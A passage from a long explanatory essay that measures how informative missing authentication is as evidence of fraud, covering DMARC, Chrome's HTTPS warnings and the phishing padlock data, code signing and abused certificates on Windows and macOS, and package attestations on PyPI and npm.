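Small senders have the fewest people to deal with such problems. *Bad idea* (2013), written by a man who ran a personal mail server, objected that Gmail's "Bulk Senders Guidelines" for IPv6 applied to him too. He lacked one of the DNS entries they required. In *Can't send to gmail accounts*, a thread on Mozilla's support forum, people whose mail Gmail had blocked as unauthenticated posted the error messages. The advice was to ask their email provider to change the settings, since many personal domains were not fully set up. In Mailgun's survey, 36.9% of senders did not know about the 2024 requirements.

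### DMARC in 2026

The number of domains with DMARC policies grew from about 80,000 in 2013 to 162,000 in 2016, by Google's count. In the first 60 days of 2024, as the bulk rules took effect, Valimail saw 2.5 million domains add email authentication, a DMARC record or both.

But a DMARC record is not necessarily a declaration. Hu and Wang found that 5.1% of the million most popular domains had a valid record in January 2018, and that 78% of those records had the policy "none". Only 0.6% of the million domains published "reject". The 2024 rules also accept "none", so a sender can meet them without asking receivers to refuse unauthenticated mail sent in its name. When a domain's policy is "none", a receiver has to estimate s from the domain's past mail or from similar senders.

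On 20 May 2026, the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) published a revised DMARC in three documents. Herr and Levine (2026) edited the main one, *Domain-Based Message Authentication, Reporting, and Conformance (DMARC)*, which replaced the 2015 version. The revision put DMARC on the IETF's standards track for the first time.

*IETF Publishes Updated DMARC Specification* (2026) lists, among other changes, two that affect what a domain can declare. The old standard let an owner ask receivers to apply its policy to only a percentage of failing messages, which left receivers unsure how to treat any particular message. The new version drops that option. It also adds a separate policy for subdomains that do not exist, so the café can ask receivers to reject mail from billing.cafe.example, a name it has never used but a forger might invent.

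## HTTPS: browser warnings on unencrypted pages

Browsers, like Gmail, at first ignored a missing proof of identity and later interrupted people over it. More than two years before its first warning, Google's Chrome team published the levels of HTTPS adoption at which it might act, so its plan can be compared with what it did.

### What HTTPS adds to HTTP

When the café owner opens wholesaler.example in a browser, the page travels through the café's wifi router, an Internet provider and several other networks. With plain HTTP, anyone who controls one of them can read, alter or replace the page. HTTPS sends the same messages over an encrypted connection. Felt, Barnes and colleagues list three protections in *Measuring HTTPS Adoption on the Web*: the networks in between cannot read the messages, modify them or pose as the server the browser meant to reach.

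For the third, the wholesaler's server presents a certificate in which a certification authority vouches that the holder of a particular key controls the name wholesaler.example. The browser is the verifier and the website is the sender. The cheapest certificates confirm only control of the name, so a thief who registers who1esaler.example, with a digit in place of a letter, can get a valid certificate for it.

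### The 65/75/85 proposal

In 2014, browsers treated a missing certificate more leniently than an invalid one. Chrome covered the page with a warning if a site's certificate failed the check, but showed a neutral icon if the site used plain HTTP.

On 12 December 2014, Palmer asked four mailing lists to discuss the Chrome security team's plan to mark HTTP pages as non-secure (*Proposal*, 2014). He argued that surveillance and tampering were already common, citing among other examples Comcast, an Internet provider that had inserted its own advertisements into pages people read over its wifi. He also cited research showing that people generally don't notice when a security indicator is missing. Yet browsers never warned users when a connection had no security at all.

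The full text, in Chromium's *Marking HTTP As Non-Secure*, sorts sites into three states. "Secure" means valid HTTPS. "Dubious" means valid HTTPS with a minor fault, such as a picture loaded over HTTP. "Non-secure" covers both broken HTTPS and plain HTTP. Browser makers could move from one stage to the next on fixed dates, or they could wait for adoption:

| Share of use that is secure | What the browser does |
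|---|---|
| Above 65% | Marks HTTP as dubious |
| Above 75% | Marks HTTP as non-secure |
| Above 85% | Stops marking secure sites |

The team called these numbers a "strawman" and invited people to dispute them. It also left open what to count, suggesting page loads, the separate files that make up a page, or time spent. The last step reverses the convention, since once nearly every site is secure, a browser can leave secure sites unmarked and label only the insecure ones.

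### Objections on the mailing lists

Several replies were about cost. Eduardo Robles Elvira, a web developer, pointed out that certificates had traditionally cost money, which had kept small sites from using them. Palmer agreed and hoped that Let's Encrypt, a new project to issue free certificates automatically, would help.

Mixed content remained a problem even with free certificates. Browsers block certain HTTP material, such as embedded videos, inside an HTTPS page, so an old site that switched could lose parts of its pages. Igor Bukanov wanted a way to turn on encryption without breaking anything. Palmer refused to weaken HTTPS for this, but conceded that switching was a collective action problem, since a site could not switch safely until the sites it borrowed material from had switched too. The owner of a one-man site with about 100,000 visitors a month reported that 99% of the work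 of switching had gone into one small mixed-content fault. He doubted that the switch had been worth the effort, but supported the proposal.

Another small site owner feared that the label would drive visitors away, much as cookie notices had convinced people that all cookies were evil. Adrienne Porter Felt of Google replied that if visitors really did not mind the lack of privacy and integrity, they would not mind being told about it.

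Christian Heutger objected that cheap certificates don't show who runs a site, so he could "then be phished, be scammed, … encrypted". Palmer answered that with HTTPS a visitor has to trust only the site, rather than the site and every network on the way to it. Jeffrey Walton thought phishers, who build fake sites to steal passwords, avoided encryption because plain HTTP triggered no browser warnings. That was a reasonable account of their incentives in 2014, but the proposal would change those incentives by adding warnings to plain HTTP pages.

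Alex Gaynor asked whether HTTP pages would ever get a full-page warning, as pages with bad certificates did. Palmer said there was no such plan and doubted it would be a good idea even once a huge share of pages were secure.

### What counts as 65%

A threshold needs an agreed measure, and Felt and colleagues showed in February 2017 how much the choice of measure matters, using data from Chrome and Firefox. A "strict" count of page loads includes only new pages, while an "extended" count adds moves within a page, such as clicking on a friend's name on Facebook. A third measure is the time a page spends in front of the user. Firefox also counted individual requests, but these are a poor measure of what people experience, because the Washington Post's home page alone made 262.

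In their example, Alice and Bob both search Google and read the same nine HTTP pages. Alice opens each result in a new tab, so one of her ten page loads is secure. Bob presses "Back" after each result and reloads Google, so about half of his page loads are secure.

The Chrome figures for one week in February 2017 differ almost as much:

| Chrome users | Strict page loads over HTTPS | Extended page loads | Time |
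|---|---|---|---|
| United States, Windows | 63% | 77% | 76% |
| United States, Android | 57% | 63% | 55% |
| Germany, Windows | 56% | 71% | 68% |
| Japan, Windows | 36% | 55% | 52% |

Americans on Windows had not reached the proposal's first threshold by the strict count, but in the same week they had passed the second by the extended count. Felt and colleagues recommended the time measure for changes to parts of the browser that stay on screen, which would include a label in the address bar. They also advised splitting the figures by country and device; a single worldwide threshold would not have suited both Japan and the United States.

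HTTPS adoption is much lower when measured by website rather than by page load. Of roughly a million sites, 40% could be reached over HTTPS and only 10% sent visitors there by default. The gap between the two measures was still wide in July 2018, when Duo's *Google Marks Popular Sites as Not Secure for Using HTTP* reported that 73% of page loads worldwide were secure, but that Chrome would mark more than half of the top million sites as not secure.

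### What Chrome did

| Date | Change in Chrome | HTTPS share around that time |
|---|---|---|
| January 2017 | "Not secure" on HTTP pages that ask for passwords or card numbers | Just over 50% of desktop page loads |
| October 2017 | The same label when the user types anything into an HTTP page, and on every HTTP page in Incognito mode | 66% of page loads |
| July 2018 | The label on all HTTP pages | 76% on Android, 85% on ChromeOS |
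| September 2018 | No more "Secure" label on HTTPS pages | About the same |
| October 2018 | The HTTP label turns red when the user types | About the same |
| September 2023 | A neutral icon replaces the padlock | Over 95% on Windows |
| October 2026 | Chrome asks before it opens a public HTTP site | 98% on Windows, over 99% on Android and Mac (public sites, 2025) |

The first warning came well before HTTPS adoption reached 65%. Google's *Moving towards a more secure web* (2016) announced it when a little over half of desktop page loads used HTTPS, and limited it to pages where an eavesdropper could steal a password or card number. In the response threshold, M is larger for these pages because a missed attack does more harm, so a warning is worthwhile at a lower level of adoption. The next step came in 2017, which ended with 66% of page loads on HTTPS, according to the Electronic Frontier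 Foundation, a digital rights group (EFF, 2017).

Chrome began labelling all HTTP pages "not secure" in July 2018, when the HTTPS share of its traffic was close to the proposed 75%. Google's *A secure web is here to stay* (2018) had announced the date five months earlier, when the share was just over 68% on Android and Windows. The team expected the share to keep rising, and product manager Emily Schechter predicted in iTnews' *Chrome will mark all HTTP sites 'not secure' from July* that "the balance will be tipped enough" by July. The share on Android had reached 76% by then, according to Google's *A milestone for Chrome security*.

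But the label was grey, which was milder than the proposal's second step of treating HTTP like broken HTTPS. In *Evolving Chrome's security indicators*, Schechter (2018) explained that HTTP had been too common for a strong red warning on every page. Chrome added a red warning in October 2018, but only on pages where the user typed something. The team was even slower to stop marking secure pages. It removed the word "Secure" when HTTPS was at around the proposed 85%, by a generous count, but kept the padlock for another five years, until HTTPS had passed 95% on Windows.

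Between September 2016 and July 2018, the number of the top 100 sites that used HTTPS by default rose from 37 to 83. It is hard to tell whether the warnings caused this growth, because over the same period Let's Encrypt was giving away millions of certificates, Google's search engine ranked HTTPS sites slightly higher, and the US government was moving its own sites to HTTPS.

### A question before the page opens

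Thompson, Acer and colleagues (2025) reported in *HTTPS by default* that HTTPS rose from 30–45% of page loads in 2015, depending on the platform, to 95–99% around 2020, and has grown little since. They argued that an attacker needs only one HTTP page load to get a foothold, and announced that from October 2026 Chrome would ask permission before a user's first visit to any public site without HTTPS.

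In October 2026, DeBlasio, Trouton and colleagues (2026) announced in *Chrome Now Warns Before Insecure HTTP Connections* that the change was on by default for everyone, after an earlier release to people who had chosen Chrome's Enhanced Protection. They wrote that people overlook the old label and that it appears only after the connection has exposed the user's data. It also never appears, they wrote, when an HTTP address immediately forwards the browser to an HTTPS one, although an attacker can intervene at that moment.

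Asking users about every HTTP page would still have been a nuisance, so the team looked at which pages still used HTTP. The largest group was private addresses, such as the settings page of a home router at 192.168.0.1. Thousands of routers share that address, so no authority can certify that one of them owns it. These devices are like honest operators that cannot sign, and Chrome exempts them. Excluding private addresses raises the HTTPS share from 84% to nearly 97% on Linux and from 95% to 98% on Windows. The exemption weakens protection somewhat, but only against attackers on the user's own network.

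Chrome also remembers the user's answer and asks again only if the user hasn't visited the site for at least two weeks, according to *Chrome puts insecure sites behind a permission prompt* (Pogorelec, 2026). In early data from the release, nearly 95% of desktop users saw no such warning in a given week, and fewer than 1% saw three or more.

Browsers now treat a missing certificate almost the same as an invalid one, so attackers have lost much of the advantage they once gained by leaving out HTTPS. What counts as invalid also keeps changing. From March 2027, Chrome will show full-page warnings for certificates that depend on a certificate authority's P-256 key, a common type, according to Google's *Keeping HTTPS Connections Safe in Chrome* (2026).

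### Phishing sites with padlocks

The encrypted phishing that Heutger complained about became common within four years. PhishLabs, a security company, examined 54,631 phishing sites in the third quarter of 2017 and found HTTPS on almost a quarter, up from under 3% a year before, according to the *Phishing Activity Trends Report, 3rd Quarter 2017* from the Anti-Phishing Working Group (APWG), an industry association. The share was 49% a year later, according to CircleID's *Half of Phishing Sites in the Wild Have SSL Certificates* (2018). It reached almost three quarters in APWG's *Phishing Activity Trends Report, 4th Quarter 2019*, and four in five in the third quarter of 2020, according to PhishLabs.

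PhishLabs' *More Than Half of Phishing Sites Use HTTPS* attributed the rise to free certificates and to the spread of HTTPS, which browser warnings had encouraged. Phishers often put their pages on legitimate sites they have broken into, so the pages gain a padlock when the site's owner installs a certificate. The warnings on HTTP pages therefore raised both h and s.

These figures allow a rough estimate of how strongly the padlock indicated that a page was honest. If a fraction s of honest page loads and a fraction h of phishing pages use HTTPS, a padlock divides the odds of phishing by s/h, and a missing padlock multiplies them by (1 − h)/(1 − s).

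| Quarter | Phishing sites with HTTPS (h) | Page loads over HTTPS (s) | A padlock divides the odds by | A missing padlock multiplies them by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q3 2016 | Under 3% | 50% | At least 17 | 1.9 |
| Q3 2017 | 25% | 66% | 2.6 | 2.2 |
| Q3 2018 | 49% | 73% | 1.5 | 1.9 |
| Q4 2019 | 74% | 95% | 1.3 | 5 |
| Q3 2020 | 80% | 95% | 1.2 | 4 |

In 2016, "look for the lock" was useful advice against phishing, but by 2018 it was almost useless because the share of phishing sites with HTTPS had risen from almost none to half. A missing padlock was still modest evidence of phishing. Honest sites had also adopted HTTPS quickly, so phishing sites remained about twice as likely as honest ones to lack it.

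The last column is less reliable because it compares phishing *sites* with honest *page loads*. PhishLabs found that by late 2020 phishing sites used HTTPS more often than websites in general. When sites are compared with sites, the ratio drops below 1, and a missing padlock is slight evidence that a site is honest. For somebody who has just clicked on a link, page loads are the better guide to honest pages, since most of the pages people open belong to a few large sites. The reports don't include counts of how often people opened each phishing page.

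Many people went on trusting the padlock. Help Net Security's *Google Chrome will lose the "lock" icon for HTTPS-secured sites* quotes the Chrome team's 2021 finding that only 11% of study participants understood exactly what the padlock meant. By the time the team removed the icon, nearly all phishing sites had one.

### HSTS: a promise never to use HTTP

For most sites, a browser that receives an HTTP page can't tell whether the site doesn't support HTTPS or an attacker has blocked the HTTPS version. A site can remove this uncertainty in advance with HTTP Strict Transport Security (HSTS). Over a secure connection, it sends the browser an instruction to use only HTTPS for a stated period, often six months or more. During that period, the browser changes every HTTP link to the site to HTTPS. If it can't connect securely, it refuses to load the page and doesn't let the user bypass the error.

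A site that uses HSTS has declared that browsers should connect to it only over HTTPS, much as a domain with a DMARC policy of "reject" has declared that mail sent in its name should be authenticated. An HTTP reply in the site's name contradicts that declaration.

Like SSH's record of known servers, the promise doesn't protect the first visit, when an attacker who controls the connection can remove the instruction. Browser makers therefore ship a "preload" list of sites that have made the promise, which the browser applies from the first visit. Google went further and required HTTPS for all .app domains, so the name alone shows that a site must use it.

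Felt and colleagues found that 40% of the million sites supported HTTPS in February 2017, but 3% used HSTS and 0.3% were on the preload list. A site that declares HSTS and then lets its certificate lapse locks out its visitors, which may have deterred some owners. For sites without HSTS, browsers had to wait for general adoption of HTTPS. Chrome's new default is to try HTTPS first on every public site, much as if the site had declared HSTS, but to let the user continue if HTTPS fails.

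### A warning that is true at any level of adoption

The 65/75/85 thresholds would have been far too low for treating an unencrypted page as evidence of an attack. Suppose that attackers on the network alter one page load in 10,000 and can alter only HTTP pages. At 65% HTTPS adoption, they alter about one HTTP page load in 3,500. At 85% the rate is one in 1,500, and even at 98% it is only one in 200. A label on HTTP pages that read "someone has tampered with this page" would almost always have been wrong.

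Chrome's label instead warned that others could read or change the page in transit. That is true of every HTTP page, however much of the web is encrypted, because the missing encryption is itself the fault. Adoption affected only how often people would see the warning. They would see it on 35 of every 100 pages at 65% adoption, and on 2 at 98%. In 2016 Google said it was going slowly because users "become blind to warnings that occur too frequently". The thresholds therefore reflected how much interruption people would tolerate.

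Unlike missing encryption, a missing signature does not expose an agent's order. If the café's agent sends an unsigned order over HTTPS, it reaches the wholesaler as private and intact as a signed one would. The wholesaler could truthfully label the order "operator unknown" however many agents sign their orders, but fraud is a separate fault, which the missing signature can at most make more likely. Moving a site to HTTPS ends the exposure, whereas a thief who starts signing orders can still commit fraud, just as malicious programs can carry valid signatures.

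If the wholesaler used Chrome's thresholds to decide when to label unsigned orders "probably fraudulent", the label would be wrong nearly every time. If 1% of orders are fraudulent and thieves never sign, 97% of unsigned orders are honest when 65% of honest orders are signed, and 94% are honest when 85% are signed.

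## Code signing on Windows and macOS

When somebody opens a downloaded program, Windows and macOS check whether its developer signed it. In a large sample of downloads from 2014, malicious programs carried signatures about twice as often as benign ones, even though a code-signing certificate costs money and names a person or company whose identity an authority has checked. The expense and the identity check should have made a missing signature a better warning here than on the web. Microsoft and Apple have since added other checks and now block some software they used to allow.

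### How a developer signs a program

Suppose the coffee wholesaler hires a programmer to write a small Windows program that prints delivery labels. She buys a certificate that links her name to her public key. Her signing tool computes a hash of the program, a short fingerprint that changes if anybody alters the file, and signs the hash with her secret key. The tool stores the signature and the certificate inside the file.

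People may still run a program years after its developer's signing certificate expires. *Certified PUP* (Kotzias, Matic and colleagues, 2015) explains that the developer can have a timestamping authority certify when it saw the signed program, and the signature then normally stays valid past the expiry date.

The certificate authority checks that the applicant exists and is who they claim to be. *Understanding the Status and Strategies of the Code Signing Abuse Ecosystem* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that authorities often rely on government records and company databases, whose quality varies by country. An Extended Validation (EV) certificate requires stricter checks. The authority doesn't examine the program for either kind of certificate, and the developer may not have written it yet.

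Apple itself issues the certificates for Mac programs distributed outside its App Store, to members of a developer program that costs $99 a year. It also requires notarization, in which developers upload each finished program and Apple issues a signed ticket if an automated scan finds no malware. The ticket attests that the program passed the scan, whereas a certificate only identifies the developer.

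### From warnings to blocks

On Windows, SmartScreen checks the reputation of programs that come from the Internet. If neither the file nor its publisher has an established reputation, SmartScreen shows a warning, which the user can usually dismiss. A signed program can benefit from its publisher's reputation, but an unsigned one has only the reputation of that exact file, so each new version starts with none.

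Smart App Control, a stricter feature of Windows 11, covers all the code a program loads. *Smart App Control* (Lawrence, 2026) explains that Windows looks up unsigned code in a Microsoft cloud service and runs it only if the service identifies it as trustworthy.

On Macs, Gatekeeper blocks downloaded programs that lack a proper signature or notarization. Users could bypass it by Control-clicking the program and choosing "Open" until Apple removed that shortcut in 2024. They now have to approve the program in the Privacy & Security section of System Settings.

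| Date | Software | Change |
|---|---|---|
| 2006 | Windows drivers | 64-bit Windows Vista refuses to load unsigned drivers |
| 2012 | Mac programs | Gatekeeper blocks unsigned downloads by default, with an easy override |
| 2016 | Windows drivers | Windows 10 requires an EV certificate for new kernel drivers |
| 2019 | Mac programs | macOS Catalina requires notarization for new software |
| 2022 | Windows programs | Smart App Control blocks unsigned code it doesn't recognise, on some PCs |
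| September 2024 | Mac programs | macOS Sequoia removes the Control-click override |
| April 2026 | Windows drivers | Windows begins to reject most drivers that Microsoft hasn't signed itself |

Microsoft's *Strengthening Windows trust and security through User Transparency and Consent* (2026) announced that Windows would move towards running only properly signed apps, services and drivers by default, but gave no date for the change.

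### Signing rates of benign and malicious programs

*Exploring the Long Tail of (Malicious) Software Downloads* (Rahbarinia, Balduzzi and Perdisci, 2017) measured signing rates for benign and malicious Windows programs in seven months of records from 2014, covering more than a million computers monitored by the security company Trend Micro. A file counted as malicious if at least one of ten leading antivirus products flagged it. It counted as benign if it appeared on a list of known good software, or if every antivirus product still passed it almost two years later.

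Of the malicious files, 66% were signed, compared with 30.7% of the benign ones. The likelihood ratio for a missing signature was therefore 0.34/0.693, or 0.49. Because malicious files were signed more often than benign ones (h > s), a missing signature was evidence that a file was benign. Among the labelled files, 90% of the signed ones were malicious, compared with 68% of the unsigned ones.

| Kind of malicious file | Share signed | Likelihood ratio for a missing signature |
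|---|---|---|
| All | 66% | 0.49 |
| Droppers, which install other malware | 85.6% | 0.21 |
| Potentially unwanted programs | 76.0% | 0.35 |
| Ransomware | 44.4% | 0.80 |
| Bots, which let an attacker control the computer | 1.5% | 1.4 |
| Banking malware | 1.2% | 1.4 |

Rahbarinia and colleagues suggested that droppers and unwanted programs are signed so often because their distributors usually have to persuade a person to open them. Bots and banking malware were rarely signed. Among files downloaded through a web browser, 81% of the malicious ones and 32.1% of the benign ones were signed, which lowers the ratio of unsigned rates (malicious to benign) to 0.28.

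The sample left out much of the software that people use most, because it included only files that fewer than 20 of the monitored computers had already downloaded and excluded trusted sources such as Microsoft's updates. Large companies usually sign their programs, so s would be higher if the sample covered all downloads. With h at 66%, a missing signature would be evidence of malware only if s were above 66%.

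Another weakness is that 83% of the files were unlabelled. About 38% of those were signed. If all the unlabelled files were benign, the ratio would be 0.55, and if all were malicious, it would be 0.85. It could rise above 1 only if the signed unlabelled files were benign much more often than the unsigned ones.

Other studies found very different values of h because they counted different things. Kotzias and colleagues examined about 342,000 malicious or unwanted programs, most of them from a public malware collection, and found that 42% were signed. Between 88% and 95% of the signed programs were unwanted programs, such as adware, rather than malware. Their counts imply that roughly 85% of the unwanted programs were signed, but only 9% of the malware. They excluded benign files, so their data can't give a likelihood ratio.

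Dumitraș (2015) reported that 55.5% of malicious downloaders, programs that fetch other malware, were signed, but that only 22.4% had valid certificates. *Certified Malware* (Kim, Kwon and Dumitras, 2017) estimated that only one in 67 of the files Symantec's antivirus software detected were signed. That estimate may be low because it counts a file as unsigned if Symantec's separate download records didn't name a signer.

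Even so, a lower h wouldn't have made the missing signature very informative in 2014. Only 30.7% of benign files were signed, so the likelihood ratio could not have exceeded 1.4 even if no malicious file had been signed.

### How malware gets a valid signature

Kim and colleagues looked for malware with correct signatures and, after strict filtering, found 189 samples that used 111 certificates. They traced most of the certificates to one of four causes:

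| Probable cause | Certificates |
|---|---|
| Somebody stole or misused a legitimate developer's key | 72 |
| Somebody got a certificate in the name of a real company | 22 |
| Somebody got a certificate through a shell company | 5 |
| Malware infected a developer's computer and entered programs before the developer signed them | 3 |

The most common problem was therefore on the developers' side, and the authority's identity check could not have prevented it. Of the eight affected developers who replied to the researchers, five had not known about the abuse. Criminals can also buy certificates. *Issued for Abuse* (Kozák, Kwon and colleagues, 2018) studied four leading vendors in this underground trade.

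The problem has grown since then. Zhao and colleagues collected 3.2 million signed files that were malicious or unwanted, and identified 43,286 abused certificates. Many of the signatures were crude copies that fail the check, but 11,797 certificates from public authorities had signed outright malware. Four times as many malicious files used stolen certificates or other people's identities in 2017–2023 as in the previous seven years. The study included only signed files, so it doesn't show whether h has risen.

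Rogue Authority's *A signed “photo” that installs Python* (2026), a malware analysis written by an AI agent, describes a program signed with a Microsoft certificate valid for only three days. Rogue Authority's *Five layers deep* (2026) describes attackers who had an EV certificate in the name of a Norwegian chiropractic practice. Antipov's *75 украденных подписей DigiCert и троян 2008 года* (2026) reports that hackers stole 75 signatures from DigiCert, a large certificate authority, after getting into its systems through a screenshot in a support request.

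### Why revocation often fails

A certificate authority can revoke a certificate after somebody abuses it. But Zhao and colleagues found that authorities had revoked only 17.56% of the certificates that signed malware. Kim and colleagues had found 24% in a much smaller sample.

Timestamps make revocation harder. If a thief steals a key in June, the authority can set the revocation date to June, which keeps the developer's earlier programs valid. But if the authority picks a date after the thief's first signature, malware signed before that date stays valid too. Zhao and colleagues found such mistakes in 24% of the revoked certificates they could check. When a criminal bought the certificate, Kotzias and colleagues recommended dating the revocation back to the day of issue to invalidate everything the buyer signed.

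Sometimes a certificate authority can't revoke a certificate. Windows requires the authority to sign the revocation notice with the same key it used to issue the certificate, and some authorities have to destroy that key when the key's own certificate expires. Zhao and colleagues called certificates that can't be revoked for this reason "ghost certificates", and found that 39% of the abused certificates that had not been revoked met the conditions for one.

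Attackers can also replace a revoked certificate. Rogue Authority's *A font with no letters* (2026) describes a fake installer signed with a certificate in one person's name. After the authority revoked that certificate, the same installer appeared with one in another person's name. Revocation makes signing more expensive for criminals, but it lowers h only if they can't easily get another certificate.

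Some antivirus products even treated an invalid signature as a reason to trust a program. Kim and colleagues took five known ransomware programs and attached signatures copied from other files. The signatures didn't match the programs, so a correct check would have rejected them, but 34 antivirus products missed at least one program that they had detected when it was unsigned.

### Reputation and malware scans

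Smart App Control's cloud check can make a missing signature informative again by removing well-known benign programs from the unsigned group. In the 2014 sample, 69.3% of benign files and 34% of malicious ones were unsigned. If the cloud service recognised 95% of the unsigned benign files and approved none of the unsigned malicious ones, Windows would block about 3.5% of all benign files and 34% of all malicious ones, for a likelihood ratio of about 10. If the service recognised only half of the unsigned benign files, Windows would block benign and malicious files at about the same rate, and a block would not help distinguish them.

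A cloud service can easily learn about an unsigned program with a million users, but it has little data on one with twelve. Rahbarinia and colleagues could not classify most of the rare files they studied, even after two years. So "unsigned and unknown" may be a good warning for the kinds of software most people use and a poor one for specialised tools.

Microsoft partly avoids this problem by turning the feature on selectively. According to Lawrence, Smart App Control starts in an evaluation mode, in which Windows monitors how the computer is used to determine whether to block anything. The feature works well for most consumers but causes too much trouble for developers and many companies, who often run unsigned or little-known code. In effect, Windows estimates s for each computer instead of using one figure for all of them.

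Windows or an antivirus product has to recognise signed malware by means other than reputation. Notarization addresses the problem more directly, because a thief with a stolen Apple certificate still has to get each program past Apple's scan, and Apple can withdraw the ticket later. This should lower h for notarized programs, but the studies above covered only Windows files, so they don't measure the size of the effect.

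### Drivers

Microsoft enforces signing most strictly for drivers, the programs that let Windows control devices such as printers. Kernel drivers run in the core of the operating system, so a malicious one can do enormous damage. Blocking unsigned kernel drivers is therefore worthwhile even if a smaller share of them are signed than would be needed to justify blocking unsigned ordinary programs.

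Since Vista, 64-bit Windows has required signatures on drivers, so nearly all drivers that load on those computers are signed. Attackers responded by signing their own drivers. Stuxnet, malware discovered in 2010, included drivers signed with keys stolen from two Taiwanese companies, as Kim and colleagues noted.

Microsoft then changed who may sign. Under an older program, outside authorities gave driver developers certificates that Windows trusted. *Advancing Windows driver security* (Waxman, 2026) says that the vetting varied, that the certificates gave "zero assurances" about the security of the code, and that criminals stole developers' keys. Microsoft closed the program in 2021, but Windows went on trusting the old drivers. Since the April 2026 update, Windows has been moving to a policy of loading by default only drivers that Microsoft has scanned, tested and signed, plus a list of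 reputable older ones.

The policy first records the drivers it would block. Microsoft's *The Windows Driver Policy* explains that blocking begins only after 100 hours of use and three restarts in which none of these drivers loads. If one loads, the count goes back to zero. A computer that depends on an old driver therefore keeps working but stays unprotected. Once blocking begins, users can't make an exception for a single driver. Companies can approve their own drivers if they control the keys that their computers use to start up securely.

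A related protection, which allows only trusted code to run in the kernel, began to reach more computers in October 2026, according to Microsoft's *Expanding memory integrity protection across Windows devices* (2026).

### Developers without certificates

Independent developers object that these rules put them at a disadvantage because they are small. Kotzias and colleagues found one-year certificates for between $60 and $499 in 2015, and Zhao and colleagues give a price of $539 at DigiCert. That is a lot for somebody who gives a program away. A hobbyist without a registered company, or in a country with poor public records, may also struggle to pass the identity check.

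High certificate prices don't seem to deter criminals. Zhao and colleagues compared the ten largest certificate authorities and found no significant relationship between the price of a certificate and the number abused, although with only ten authorities they could easily have missed a real relationship.

An honest new developer who buys a certificate may still face warnings. Kim and colleagues pointed out that a shell company's certificate starts without a reputation in SmartScreen, and so does a new developer's. In 2017, an EV certificate gave its owner a good reputation immediately, which favoured developers who could afford one.

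Microsoft's plan to run only signed software by default would make the problem worse. In the opinion piece *User control is also the wrong way for Windows*, Förster accepted that the plan might make sense from a security officer's point of view, but complained that Microsoft had left central questions unanswered.

Microsoft addressed such concerns in advance. It promised "freedom to install any app and openness to every developer", said that existing well-behaved apps would continue to work, and planned to introduce the change in phases. Users will be able to make exceptions for particular apps. Apple also still lets users approve a program in System Settings. Lawrence advises developers to sign their code.

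These exceptions keep unsigned software available, but they don't make certificates cheaper or easier to get. If the programmer leaves her label-printing program unsigned, she has to teach the wholesaler's staff to override the block, using the same instructions a criminal would give them for an unsigned program.

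## Software packages: a maintainer who stops signing

Like most programmers, the wholesaler's programmer built her label-printing program partly from packages, which are reusable pieces of code that volunteers and companies publish in public registries such as npm for JavaScript and PyPI for Python. *Signing in Four Public Software Package Registries* (Schorlemmer, Kalu et al., 2024) cites a survey in which commercial projects used an average of 595 open-source packages each. If somebody steals one maintainer's password and publishes a malicious version of their package, it can spread to thousands of programs within hours.

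Most packages are unsigned, so a missing signature usually means little. But when a maintainer has signed every release for two years and the newest one is unsigned, the change can be strong evidence that something is wrong, even on a registry where hardly anybody signs.

### From a maintainer's key to a build record

In the older method, a maintainer signs the package on her own computer with a PGP key and uploads the signature with the package. Users have to find her public key and confirm that it is hers. The signature doesn't show which source code the package came from.

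Newer attestations come from the build system. Many projects keep their source code on a site such as GitHub, where an automatic script, called a workflow, turns the code into a package. When the workflow runs, the build service confirms the workflow's identity to Sigstore, a signing service, which issues a short-lived certificate that names the repository, the workflow file and the branch or tag. The workflow then signs a record that links the package to its origin, including the exact version of the source code, as PyPI (2024) explained when it introduced the feature. PyPI checks each attestation at upload and rejects any that fail. npm had introduced a similar system in 2023, according to *Cryptographic Registry Provenance* (2026).

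The maintainer no longer has a key to guard or lose. But LWN, a Linux news site, pointed out a drawback: everyone depends on central authorities and a few identity providers.

A related feature, trusted publishing, lets the workflow log in to the registry under its own identity, so the maintainer doesn't have to store a password or long-lived access token in the workflow. A thief who has only the maintainer's password can upload a package from any computer, but the upload will normally lack both the attestation and the trusted-publisher record.

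An attestation doesn't show that the code is safe, and even the origin it records can be slightly wrong. *Reproducibility is Not Enough* (Solarin, Kalu and colleagues, 2026) documents workflows that changed the source code after starting and then published the result. The attestation pointed to the version that had triggered the workflow, not the one in the package.

### Why PyPI dropped PGP

PyPI stopped accepting PGP signatures in May 2023. Stufft (2023) reported in *Removing PGP from PyPI* that 1,069 keys had produced about 50,000 signatures in the previous three years. About 30% of the keys were not on any major public key server, and nearly half of the rest had other problems, such as having expired, which left only 36% that allowed a meaningful check. Even if those keys had made all the signatures, they would have covered only 0.3% of the files uploaded in that period. At that rate,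 a missing signature is at most 1.003 times as likely when something is wrong as when nothing is.

In the forum thread *GPG Signature support removed from PyPI*, one participant objected that maintainers had not necessarily lacked interest in signing, because PyPI's administrators had talked for years about removing the feature, which gave people little reason to start using it.

### What gets maintainers to sign

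Schorlemmer and colleagues compared PyPI with three other registries. Maven Central holds Java packages, Docker Hub holds ready-to-run software images, and Hugging Face holds machine learning models.

| Registry | Signing in 2023 | Share signed | Share of signatures that were valid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maven Central | Required | 97.1% | 72.9% |
| Docker Hub | Optional, with a dedicated tool | 1.0% | 100% |
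| PyPI | Optional until May, then removed | 0.2% | 48.4% |
| Hugging Face | Optional | 0.1% | 23.9% |

The registry's own policy had the biggest effect on signing. Signing fell on PyPI after March 2018, when the site removed parts of its interface that encouraged people to sign. It rose on Docker Hub after a 2019 update made information about images more visible. Docker Hub's tool prevented faulty signatures but didn't lead many people to sign. News of attacks had no measurable effect, even news of the 2020 SolarWinds attack, one of the largest ever on the software supply chain.

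However, a signing requirement applies to attackers too, so it doesn't make a missing signature a useful warning. Some of Maven Central's unsigned files came from other registries, and Maven had waived the requirement for them.

Adoption of the newer attestations is higher, but the figure depends heavily on what one counts:

| What was counted | Share signed | Likelihood ratio for a missing attestation (h = 0) |
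|---|---|---|
| Packages on npm, PyPI and two other registries, by latest release (2026) | 2.0–6.6%, depending on the registry | 1.02–1.07 |
| All uploads to PyPI (2025) | 17% | 1.2 |
| Random npm packages with regular releases (2024–2026) | 25.9% | 1.3 |
| Popular npm packages with regular releases (2024–2026) | 51.4% | 2.1 |

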